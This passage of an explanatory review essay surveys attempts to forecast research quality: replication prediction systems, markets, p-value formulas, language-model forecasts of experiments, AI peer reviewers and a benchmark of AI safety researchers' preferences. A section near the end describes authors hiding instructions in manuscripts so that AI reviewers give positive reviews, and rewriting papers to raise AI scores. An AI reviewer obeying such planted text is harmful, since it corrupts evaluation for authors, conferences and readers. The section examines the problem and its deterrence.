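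The third system, A+, came from the company Two Six Technologies. *Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research* (Gelman, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes what seems to be its forerunner. One model labelled each passage as methods, results and so on. Another picked out details such as sample sizes and reasons for excluding participants, while fixed rules found the statistical tests. The software then linked everything into a map of the paper's argument. But the replication forecasts reported in 2021 used only the p-value and whether the paper gave an effect size. They were right for 10 of 11 psychology papers. Predicting that every paper would fail to replicate would have been right for seven.

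The final results were much worse. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that the three systems matched the distribution of human experts' assessments modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that did not. Brian Nosek, who heads the Center for Open Science, told Zimmer (2026) of *The New York Times* that AI was picking up some kind of signal but would have to get much more accurate before anyone could use it on its own.

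### Learning from experts' forecasts

The SCORE teams designed their systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim, because SCORE had expert forecasts for thousands of claims and replication results for far fewer. Ought had similar reasons for collecting many fast judgments and only a few slow ones.

Matching the distribution of experts' forecasts is not much of an achievement, because a program that assigned those same forecasts to claims at random would match it perfectly but be useless for telling which claims are likely to replicate.

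A program can predict individual forecasts fairly well and still miss the part of them that predicts replication. Suppose that claims with strong evidence replicate 70% of the time and claims with weak evidence 30% of the time. Experts can judge the evidence, but they also trust prestigious journals, even though prestige makes no difference to replication in this example. They give 70% to claims with strong evidence in prestigious journals, 30% to claims with weak evidence in obscure journals, and 50% to everything else. A program that recognises journals but cannot judge evidence will predict 60% for claims in prestigious journals and 40% for claims in obscure ones. If all four kinds of claim are equally common, its predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with the experts' forecasts and of zero with the replication results.

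This may be part of what went wrong in SCORE, but probably not all of it, because programs trained directly on replication results have struggled too.

### A public competition in three rounds

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) gave teams the results of hundreds of earlier replications and asked them to score the replicability of new claims from 0 to 1. For each claim, the teams received its text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. One claim was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = 0.006). Teams could use any automated method. They did not know the replication results for the new claims, which SCORE had not yet published.

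The table uses each team's best set of scores, which the Center picked after the results were known. This makes the teams look somewhat better than they would have in real use.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the claims | SCORE | SCORE | Health research |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
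| Gap in replication rate between the top and bottom fifths of scores | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In round 1, every team did worse than someone who gave each claim a 50% chance. The teams' scores had almost no resolution, since the claims they rated highest replicated only 4 percentage points more often than the ones they rated lowest. When scores have no resolution, varying them only makes the Brier score worse. If they typically differ from the overall replication rate by 15 points, the Brier score is about 0.25 + 0.15² = 0.27.

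The Center for Open Science found that both resolution and calibration improved in Round 2. About 78% of the highest-rated claims replicated, compared with 33% of the lowest-rated, and replication rates rose fairly steadily with the scores. The lowest scores were still too low and the highest too high. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the Center's paper on these two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. SCORE's two groups of human forecasters had a median AUC of 0.76, though on a different set of claims.

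Better teams joining the competition cannot be the only reason, because all eight teams that returned from round 1 also beat 0.25 in round 2. These teams could now learn from the round 1 results, which came from the same programme as the new claims. They also had more time to improve their methods. The published results do not show how much each helped.

Round 3 used claims from a different project, on health behaviour. According to the Center for Open Science, 61% of the highest-rated claims replicated and 29% of the lowest-rated, so the scores kept much of their resolution. Calibration seems to have worsened more, especially among the highest scores, where far fewer claims replicated than the teams predicted. The Center suggests that teams had become used to the replication rates of the first two rounds, which were up to 9 points higher.

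A lower replication rate can explain only a small part of the poor Brier scores. If every predicted probability is 9 percentage points too high, the Brier score rises by 0.09², or about 0.008. Overconfidence raises it much more. Giving a 90% chance to claims that replicate 60% of the time adds 0.09 to the score on those claims. The teams with scores well above 0.25 therefore probably had a bigger problem than predictions that were too high on average. A sample of replications from the new source would have let them correct their calibration.

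With only 41 claims, chance could also account for much of the decline. Suppose a team gives every claim either a 30% or a 70% chance and is on the right side of 50% for 60% of them. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, but chance could shift its actual score by 0.06 in either direction. The Center promised a fuller analysis of the competition for autumn 2026. For automated forecasts to be a workable way of evaluating research, it wants models to score consistently below 0.20, which is about as well as the human markets have done.

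AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* doubts that such systems can ever guide important decisions. It cites the small number of replication results, the variety of research and the strong incentives to game any system used for such decisions. Round 2 suggests that a few hundred results are enough to learn something, at least about claims from a familiar source. Round 3 gives some support to the worry about variety. The competition could not test for gaming, because the researchers had published their papers long before anyone built the models.

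### A formula that needs no replications

Replication results are scarce, but p-values are widely available. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* forecasts replication from the original p-value alone, after estimating from a field's published results how large its true effects tend to be. The formula calculates how often a replication would detect each true effect that could have produced the p-value, then averages these rates.

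Suppose that 80% of the effects in a field are small enough that a typical study has only a 17% chance of detecting them, and the other 20% are large enough to give it an 85% chance. A p-value of exactly 0.05 is about equally likely with either kind of effect, so it says little about which kind the study has found. The chance that a replication of the same size succeeds is then about 29%. A p-value of 0.0001 is about 44 times as likely with a large effect, which makes it 92% probable that the effect is large. The chance of replication is then

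0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 0.80.

The actual estimates for a p-value of 0.05 are lower still, between 10% and 25% depending on the field. Journals' preference for significant results does not change these estimates if journals select only on the p-value, because the mix of true effects behind any given p-value stays the same. Researchers still have to correct for that preference when they estimate the field's true effects, because it affects which p-values are published.

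On 70 studies that also had market prices, the formula had a Brier score of 0.216 and the markets 0.220, with economics, psychology and social science weighted equally.

| Field | Brier score, markets | Brier score, formula |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| Economics | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| Psychology | 0.243 | 0.243 |

The overall difference is too small to conclude that the formula predicts better than the markets, and each did better in one field. In psychology, both were barely more accurate than giving every study a 50% chance of replicating. But the formula costs almost nothing, and replication results were used only to check its accuracy. Anyone proposing a more elaborate system should have to show that it predicts better than the formula.

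Small adjustments to a p-value would barely change the formula's forecast, which is nearly the same for 0.06 as for 0.049. But in the example above, an author who could get a p-value down from 0.05 to 0.0001 by trying many analyses would raise the forecast from 29% to 80% without making the finding any more reliable.

### Bots trading alongside people

The Penn State team also combined its bots with human traders in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026). They trained the bots on 402 replication results and tested them on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. In April 2023, before SCORE published the results, 97 researchers traded in 12-hour markets. Each claim had a market with only bots and a hybrid market with bots and people, and 15 claims also had a market with only people.

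Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the hybrid markets mostly matched or beat the bots, but their published prices support a less favourable reading. The bots on their own priced every claim between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted that all 30 would replicate and were right about the 17 that did. The hybrid markets were right about 16. Those prices give a Brier score of 0.249 for the bots and 0.246 for the hybrid markets, practically the same as the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

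On the 15 claims with all three kinds of market, the human-only markets scored 0.244, the hybrid markets 0.258 and the bot-only markets 0.262. These differences could easily be due to chance. One of the human-only market prices may be a mistake, because the paper lists it as 0.23 but counts it as a forecast of success.

The bots may have done worse in some fields because their training data included few similar examples, with only five results from education and six from political science. But their largest average error was in psychology, which supplied 252 of the 402 results, so more data of the same kind might not have helped much. Features such as citation counts and the number of authors may be weak predictors of whether a finding will replicate.

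### Forecasting experiments before anyone runs them

Language models can also forecast a study's results from its plan, before there is any result to replicate. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models preregistered plans, nearly all for randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026.

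The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from the 21 papers released in May or later. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for a forecast equal to the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that average and 0.040 for always predicting zero. Noise in the experimental results accounted for more than a third of Astra's mean squared error on the questions where Vivalt could measure that noise.

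The models also gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Errors were generally larger when the range was wider, so the width gave some indication of how hard a result was to predict. Vivalt suggests that researchers could concentrate on questions where the forecasts are most uncertain, particularly if the answer could change a policy.

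A model might do well on this test because it had already read the results. Vivalt took several precautions:

- Each model forecast only papers released after its stated knowledge cutoff, without access to the internet.
- Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts, companion papers and news reports, and excluded papers whose findings had come out early.
- The models had to report any results they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the study, though they did recognise some results from papers that Vivalt had excluded.
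- Vivalt removed the most accurately forecast papers one by one, up to half of the sample. The models still beat the average effect of the papers that remained.

These checks make it unlikely that memorised results explain the models' success. The selection of questions is a more serious limitation. Of the 14,103 questions drawn from the research plans, only about a tenth had a published result that matched closely enough and that Vivalt could convert to a common scale. The findings therefore apply to effects that researchers reported, in studies with detailed plans, and these may be easier to predict than most.

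Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. According to Vivalt, they made these predictions from simulated responses, mostly for survey experiments in psychology and political science. Vivalt asked for the effect directly, which avoids simulating individual people, a task language models have often done poorly.

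### Why small errors can still leave replication uncertain

Forecasting the size of an effect is a different task from forecasting whether a finding will replicate. The effects in a set of new experiments vary for many reasons that a model can infer from their descriptions. For instance, a discount on a product will probably change its sales more than it changes customers' happiness. In a replication project, nearly all the original findings were significant, and the outcome often depends on whether a modest effect passes a statistical threshold.

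Suppose a model forecasts an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, and researchers test it on two groups of 1,000 people. The result will be significant if they measure an effect above about 0.088. Astra's mean squared error, after subtracting the noise in the experiments, was 0.0145. If its errors are normally distributed around zero with that variance, a forecast of 0.10 implies only a 54% chance of a significant result, while a forecast of 0.30 implies a 95% chance. A model accurate enough to be useful for estimating effects can therefore be little better than chance at predicting whether a replication will succeed, unless the expected effect is large.

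Newer models may still do better than the competition's entries did. Teams submitted their round 2 scores by January 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff. But testing newer models fairly on the same claims would be hard, because SCORE has since published its replication results and the models may have been trained on them. Organisers who want to keep testing new models will need a steady supply of unpublished replications.

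Language models may also make some evaluations cheap enough that nobody needs to predict them. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had a language model reanalyse the original data from published studies. Among studies that human researchers had also reanalysed, the model reached the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the humans in 83%. It recovered nearly the same effect size in 40%, against 28% for the humans. This higher agreement does not make the model a better judge, since some of the original conclusions may be wrong. The approach also requires the original data, which the Center for Open Science says were available for only 24% of 600 papers that SCORE checked. Reanalysing old data cannot show whether a finding would hold up in a new sample, so to learn that, researchers still need a replication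 or a forecast of one.

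## Predicting the verdicts of peer review

A replication tests whether one result holds. Institutions usually judge the quality of a paper or a whole department by asking other researchers to read the work. Britain does this through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), in which expert panels periodically grade research from the country's universities. According to REF 2029 (2026), the team preparing the next round, the results inform about £2 billion of public funding a year. Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* reports that the 2021 round cost £471 million. Spread over the eight years to 2029, that is about £59 million a year, or 3% of the funding it helps to distribute.

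### A market on chemistry departments

Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, ran a market on how 33 chemistry departments would do in the 2014 REF. The panels graded work from four stars (world-leading) down to one star or unclassified, so a department's average score could run from 0 to 4. For each department, the organisers divided this scale into eight ranges, each with a contract that paid out if the department's score fell within it. PhD students and researchers from British chemistry departments each got points worth £30 and traded for two weeks before the results came out. The organisers used the same kind of automated market maker as the replication markets.

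Only 16 people took part in the market. More than half of the departments had four traders or fewer, and two had none. Even so, the market ranked the departments well.

| Predictor | Correlation with 2014 scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Average answer in a survey of the traders | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Survey, weighted by self-rated knowledge | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Score in the previous assessment (2008) | 0.84 | 0.79 |

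The last row is a problem for the market, because anyone could look up the 2008 scores for free. Other simple metrics were less useful. Munafo and colleagues cite a study in which a department's h-index, which combines its number of papers with how often others cite them, only weakly predicted the chemistry results.

The market's errors were smaller than the survey's, but this was partly luck. All eight ranges started at the same price, which made the initial prediction for every department 2.75. That happened to be close to the weaker departments' real scores, so the market did well on departments that hardly anyone traded.

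Some of the errors were large. Liverpool had a predicted score of 2.85 but came second with 3.50. Departments could choose which staff to submit, and the share submitted ranged from about half to everyone. The more selective departments did better than the survey's forecasts, so the forecasters had to guess how selective each department would be as well as how good its research was.

Munafo and colleagues suggest that a future REF could fully assess a random subset of departments and use the market to estimate the rest. The full assessments would give traders a reason to be honest. But they doubt that a university would accept losing money because of a predicted score, and they do not recommend replacing the panels.

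### Ratings for single papers

Universities also have to decide which papers to submit. Many grade the candidates with mock panels, which takes a lot of staff time. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, and researchers at Bristol tested whether markets could help them choose (Jisc, 2020). They ran six markets on 170 research outputs at three universities, with 4 to 31 traders in each market.

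The researchers had no access to the official REF scores of individual outputs, so they used the grades from the departments' mock panels. The markets predicted these grades with over 70% accuracy, and the correlation was 0.48. But the traders and the mock panels came from the same departments, so they may have shared opinions about their colleagues' work that an official panel would not hold.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate ratings of academic research quality*, Thompson, Dreber and colleagues (2022) also trained statistical models for one market, using citation data and similar information. The models were about as accurate as the traders. Their predictions also correlated highly with the market prices, which suggests that the traders partly relied on the same metrics.

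The models were much cheaper to run than the markets. *Can prediction markets be used to help assess research quality?*, a post about the pilot, reports that the markets took about 50 minutes of staff time per paper. The post suggests using a model to settle the clearest cases, running a market on the middle group, and sending a paper to a panel only if the model and the market disagree. This saves the most reading, but the panel can't catch a mistake that the model and the traders both make unless it also reads a few papers at random.

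Many academics would object to any of this. In a survey of almost 400 university staff described by Times Higher Education, three quarters strongly disagreed with REF panels using AI to assess research outputs. An official at Research England, one of the funding bodies, called the social acceptability of AI tools "a large challenge" in Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026).

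### Two committees, one paper

Forecasts matched departments' scores much better than the grades of single papers. One reason may be that a department's score averages the grades of many pieces of work, which evens out the quirks of individual readers, while a paper's grade depends on only a few people.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The 2014 committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have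 disagreed on 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

Many of these disagreements were mild. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed some of the senior committee members what the other committee had written. The members called the paper borderline in 48% of the responses and said the other committee had been right in only 7%.

The 2021 results also show why raw accuracy is a poor way to judge a predictor of peer review. The two committees agreed on 77% of papers, but each accepted only about 23%, so predicting rejection for every paper would also have matched either committee about 77% of the time.

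The main figures are consistent with 46% of papers having a 50% chance of acceptance and the other 54% having none. Each committee would then accept 23% of papers and reject half of those the other accepted, and the two would disagree on 23% of all papers. Even a predictor given each paper's group could match one committee at most 77% of the time. Real papers probably vary more smoothly. If both their quality and the committees' errors follow bell curves, the same rate of disagreement puts the limit at about 83%.

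### Why a predictor can beat a second committee

The limit is clearer in the committees' scores than in their decisions. In 2021 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. Suppose each score is the sum of the *consensus*, the average score that very many committees would give, and an error specific to one committee. The correlation between two committees' scores is then the *reliability*, *R*, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the consensus.

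A predictor that sees only the paper can anticipate the consensus but not one committee's error. Its correlation with a single committee's scores therefore can't exceed

√*R* = √0.586 = 0.77.

A predictor's correlation of 0.65 with one committee is high relative to this limit, though it may look mediocre. Its correlation with the consensus is 0.65/0.77 = 0.84. A second human committee's correlation with the consensus is only 0.77, so the predictor is a better guide to what the field as a whole would think.

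This becomes visible when the predictor is compared with the average of several committees, because their errors partly cancel. For an average of *k* committees, the limit rises to

√(*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)).

| Correlation with | One committee | Average of 2 | Average of 10 | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the consensus | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The predictor in the example | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
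| Another human committee | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

A trained model can do this in principle because it learns from thousands of verdicts by different people. Their individual errors mostly cancel out, leaving what the verdicts have in common. If the mock panels in the REF pilot were about as reliable as a NeurIPS committee, the markets' correlation of 0.48 with the panels would correspond to a correlation of about 0.63 with the consensus.

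*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) used the 2021 experiment as a benchmark for a language model that reviews papers. On papers from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the model's accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 66.0% for human reviewers. On later papers, which it could not have seen in training, its accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 66.3% for humans. The human figures are well below 77%, probably because this accuracy measure gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight. By this test, the model predicted a committee's decision about as well as a second committee would have.

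The consensus can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose the papers with the most references. They also compared the 2014 scores with each paper's citation count seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, though rejected papers with higher scores did get more citations. Citations are a flawed measure of quality, and looking only at accepted papers narrows the range of scores, which weakens any correlation. But these results give little reason to think that a better forecast of reviewers' scores would pick out the most influential of the good papers.

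### Can language models judge a research plan?

Reviewers usually see a paper after the research is done. A judgment of the plan would be more useful to a funder choosing between AI safety proposals or an AI system deciding which experiments to run. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell if a planned experiment could test its hypothesis. The benchmark draws on 35,209 submissions to ICLR, another large machine learning conference.

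1. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores for soundness.
2. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and unsound if it was at most 2. They dropped the papers in between.
3. A language model extracted the hypothesis and the planned experiments from each paper and left out the results.
4. They checked the extracted claims against the original paper, and discarded the proposal if too few had support there.

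This left 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals. Keeping only papers that reviewers agreed on removes much of the noise that the NeurIPS experiments revealed. It also makes the test easier than real reviewing, because it leaves out the borderline cases.

Ho and colleagues gave the proposals to 12 language models, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict prompt to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. The table shows the average results. The last row is the average of the two rows above it. A model that guessed would score 50% on that row, however lenient or harsh it was.

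| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals rejected | 26.0% | 80.1% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Average of the two | 58.9% | 58.2% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt made them much harsher but, on average, no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. In Brier score terms, it changed their calibration but added no resolution. GPT-5.4 had the best result with the standard prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, and its average rose from 63% to 69%.

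The reviewers had read the whole paper, including the results, so their scores may reflect things a proposal cannot show. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. With the standard prompt, the models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound.

The experts' judgments also roughly indicate how well a person can do at this task. Ho and colleagues' published percentages imply that the experts agreed with the reviewer-based labels on 260 of the 327 proposals. They rejected 92% of the unsound proposals and approved 58% of the sound ones, for an average of 75%. On the same proposals and labels, the 12 models averaged 59% with the standard prompt, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 69%. So part of the models' shortfall comes from missing information, which limited the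 experts too, but most models also made worse use of what the proposals contained than the experts did.

The models noticed gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models had difficulty with subtler flaws. Developers have released stronger models since this test, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

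### AI reviews at a conference

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive comparison of AI and human reviews so far. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI system examined a paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. It could also run code and search the web. It finished all the reviews in less than a day, for less than $1 per paper.

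Authors and committee members then rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, in 5,834 survey responses. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were in finding technical errors (0.67 points) and in raising points they had not considered (0.61). They thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38) and to contain technical errors of their own (0.22). About half of the committee members who responded said the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught.

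The respondents were volunteers, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, adds that authors at AAAI-26 did not have to answer the AI's criticisms point by point, though journals often require this. Authors find a long list of minor complaints much less annoying when they can ignore it.

The AAAI-26 reviews also contained no scores or recommendations, so the pilot could not test whether AI can predict a verdict. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) provides evidence on this from ICLR 2026, where detection software had classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. On 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, the average human score predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.822, and the average AI score with 0.710. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the human scores, because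 most reviews were human, so their average probably contained less noise, and the people making the decisions may have ignored reviews that looked machine-written.

Baumann and colleagues also had two AI systems review 60 of the papers. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.15 with human scores and 0.49 with each other. By the same reasoning as for the committees, averaging the scores of more AI reviewers like these would raise the correlation with human scores to at most 0.15/√0.49 = 0.21, because averaging cannot remove the errors they share. These correlations are imprecise with only 60 papers, but the shared errors matter for any plan to replace a panel of people with a panel of models.

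A reviewer can also be useful without predicting the verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue that matching verdicts is a poor test because human committees often disagree. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. But pairs of AI reviewers raised the same points more often than pairs of human reviewers did (21% against 3%).

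King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, go further, reporting that AI reviews are now better on every measure they could construct. Li objects that one of the judges was ChatGPT, and that the former editors who also judged the reviews had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. Neither objection shows that the human reviews were better. Finding out would require judges who know the papers well to compare reviews without knowing who wrote them. NeurIPS has designed a similar experiment in which senior committee members assess reviews without knowing whether the reviewer had help from AI.

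### When authors write for the predictor

Authors who expect a model to help decide whether their paper is accepted have a reason to write for the model. The crudest way is to hide instructions in the paper that a model would read but a person would not notice. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts, after the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported on the practice in July 2025. Some of the hidden text only asked for a positive review, and some laid out a whole framework for the evaluation. One defence was that the text was a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules, but the study rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors.

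Most conferences now forbid hidden instructions and desk-reject papers that contain them. Publishers' rules on AI in reviewing are less consistent. Elsevier prohibits it, while Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it.

Authors can also raise their scores without breaking any rule. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers using their AI reviews. The rewriting was meant to leave the science unchanged, and nobody checked the result. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, and the papers became more alike. If the new versions were easier to read, some of the increase in scores might be deserved. But a predictor that rewards style more than human reviewers do will push authors to spend their time on style.

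The same ambiguity affects AI feedback that authors can use as often as they like. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a platform on which authors revised about 19% of submissions to a conference while it was under way, and the new versions generally got higher AI scores. The paper takes this as a sign that authors used the feedback to improve their work, but they may also have learned which changes raise the scores regardless of quality. A developer can train an AI system on millions of scored attempts, far more than the few versions a human author will try.

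Universities can game human panels too. Before the 2014 REF, they hired science writers to polish their submissions and put established researchers on the smallest part-time contracts that counted. Munafo and colleagues therefore argue that what matters is whether gaming would do more harm under a cheaper system than it does now.

One reply is that random full reviews can deter gaming. Suppose an author gains *G* by inflating a predicted verdict, and a full review, which happens with probability *r*, exposes the trick and costs the author *L*. Gaming pays, on average, if

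(1 − *r*)*G* > *rL*.

If one paper in ten gets a full review, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain to deter the author. A conference can impose a penalty that large for hidden instructions because they are clear evidence of cheating. It can also search every paper for hidden text, so it hardly needs random reviews to find these instructions.

Rewriting is harder to deter because it breaks no rule. A full review may cancel the author's advantage, but it imposes no further penalty, so *L* is zero. If one paper in ten gets a full review, the author keeps 90% of the expected gain.

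Reviewer noise would make it unfair for a conference to penalise papers that do much worse in the full review than the model predicted. Even if the model predicted the consensus perfectly, and reviewers were as consistent as those at NeurIPS in 2021, about one honest paper in twenty would score more than a standard deviation below its prediction by chance.

The conference could instead use the full reviews to estimate the average inflation and subtract it from every score. But this would lower the scores of authors who had not rewritten their papers, giving them a stronger reason to rewrite them next year.

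The full reviews also have to be independent of the predictor, which conferences cannot take for granted. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, that randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that either banned language models or allowed limited help from them. The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, but in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. According to Baumann and colleagues, the organisers flagged only about 1% of all reviews for breaking the ban and rejected 497 papers as a result. If a reviewer secretly asks a model similar to the predictor for a verdict, a paper written to please the predictor may pass the full review as well, and the audit will count the inflated prediction as correct.

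## Language models predicting AI safety researchers' preferences

Conference reviewers judge finished research, but in AI safety, expert judgment may soon be needed earlier, to choose which projects to run. Language models can draft many research proposals, and few people have the experience to judge them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict those people's preferences.

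Researchers' time ran short even while the test was being made. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote about 5,400 drafts, which one researcher would have needed nearly 900 hours to read at ten minutes each. The team had the same model discard most of them, and researchers judged only 135. An organisation that automates safety research would have to filter its ideas in a similar way, and could lose good ones if the model's judgment differs from the researchers'.

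### Building the benchmark

1. The team collected 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, which funds four-month safety projects. Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to questions that might have prompted them. One asked what research would help when defences do well on tests but fail against new attacks in real use.
2. Opus 4.6 drafted 80 proposals per question. After several rounds of filtering and rewriting, three were left for each of 45 questions.
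3. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience took part, four to a question. Each scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.
4. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
5. The team paired up proposals that the same researcher had scored, including proposals for different questions. They kept a pair if the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart.

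This gave 166 pairs. Because one proposal appeared in 40 of them, the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. A model is right about a pair if it picks the proposal the researcher scored higher.

Without the filters there would have been little to predict, because researchers agreed about which of two proposals for the same question was better only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion. That figure is based on 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

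Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, somebody had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and an experiment might settle those disagreements. In 21%, they put different weights on importance, novelty and ease of completion, so they could disagree even if they knew exactly how the project would turn out.

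### Where the 77% comes from

To estimate how well a person would do on the test, the team compared each label with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team drew the two scores separately, sometimes from different people.

Suppose the label comes from a researcher who gave one proposal a 4 and the other a 2. If the other scores drawn are 3 and 2, they agree with the label; if they are 2 and 3, they disagree; and if both are 3, the comparison is dropped as a tie. By this method, researchers agreed with the labels 77% of the time on 85 pairs. The other seven pairs produced only ties.

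Baig and colleagues think this slightly underestimates human performance, because one researcher may give a 3 where another would give a 4. When they used only researchers who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covered just 50 pairs. Dropping ties inflates the human score, because researchers who saw no difference between two proposals did not count against it, while the models had to answer every time. The estimate also depends on which pairs the team randomly removed to limit repeated proposals. Other random selections gave figures between 70% and 82%.

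As with the conference committees, even a perfect predictor of what most researchers think would not score 100%. Suppose each researcher has the same chance *a* of siding with the majority view, and their errors are independent. Two researchers then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Agreement of 77% implies that *a* is about 0.87, so a model that always predicted the majority view would match about 87% of the labels. At the 53% agreement found before discussion and filtering, it would match a single researcher only 62% of the time.

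### How much a score of 60% shows

The team tested 19 models. Each saw the instructions given to the researchers and predicted which proposal a particular researcher had preferred. The team averaged its answers over both orders of the proposals, with and without the original questions. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right on 60% of pairs. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.10,

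so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is larger, because many pairs share a proposal.

Fable 5 also had the highest score of 19 models, and the highest of many scores usually overstates the scorer's ability. If 19 people answered by flipping coins, the top scorer would get about 60% on average. The models' scores ranged from 41% to 60%, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is what coin flips would produce. Models tend to make similar choices, so their scores are not fully independent, as those of 19 coin-flippers would be, but the scores alone give little reason to think any of the models can do the task.

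Some other evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time. It also did much better on some kinds of pairs than on others.

| Pairs | Number | Researchers | Fable 5, question shown | Fable 5, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals for different questions | 74 | 76% | 69% | 61% |
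| Proposals for the same question | 18 | 82% | 31% | 47% |

The instructions told researchers to judge the ideas themselves, not how well they answered the question. Models were given the same instructions but often favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, a mistake that developers could correct. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, but the size of that gain is very uncertain because there were only 18 such pairs.

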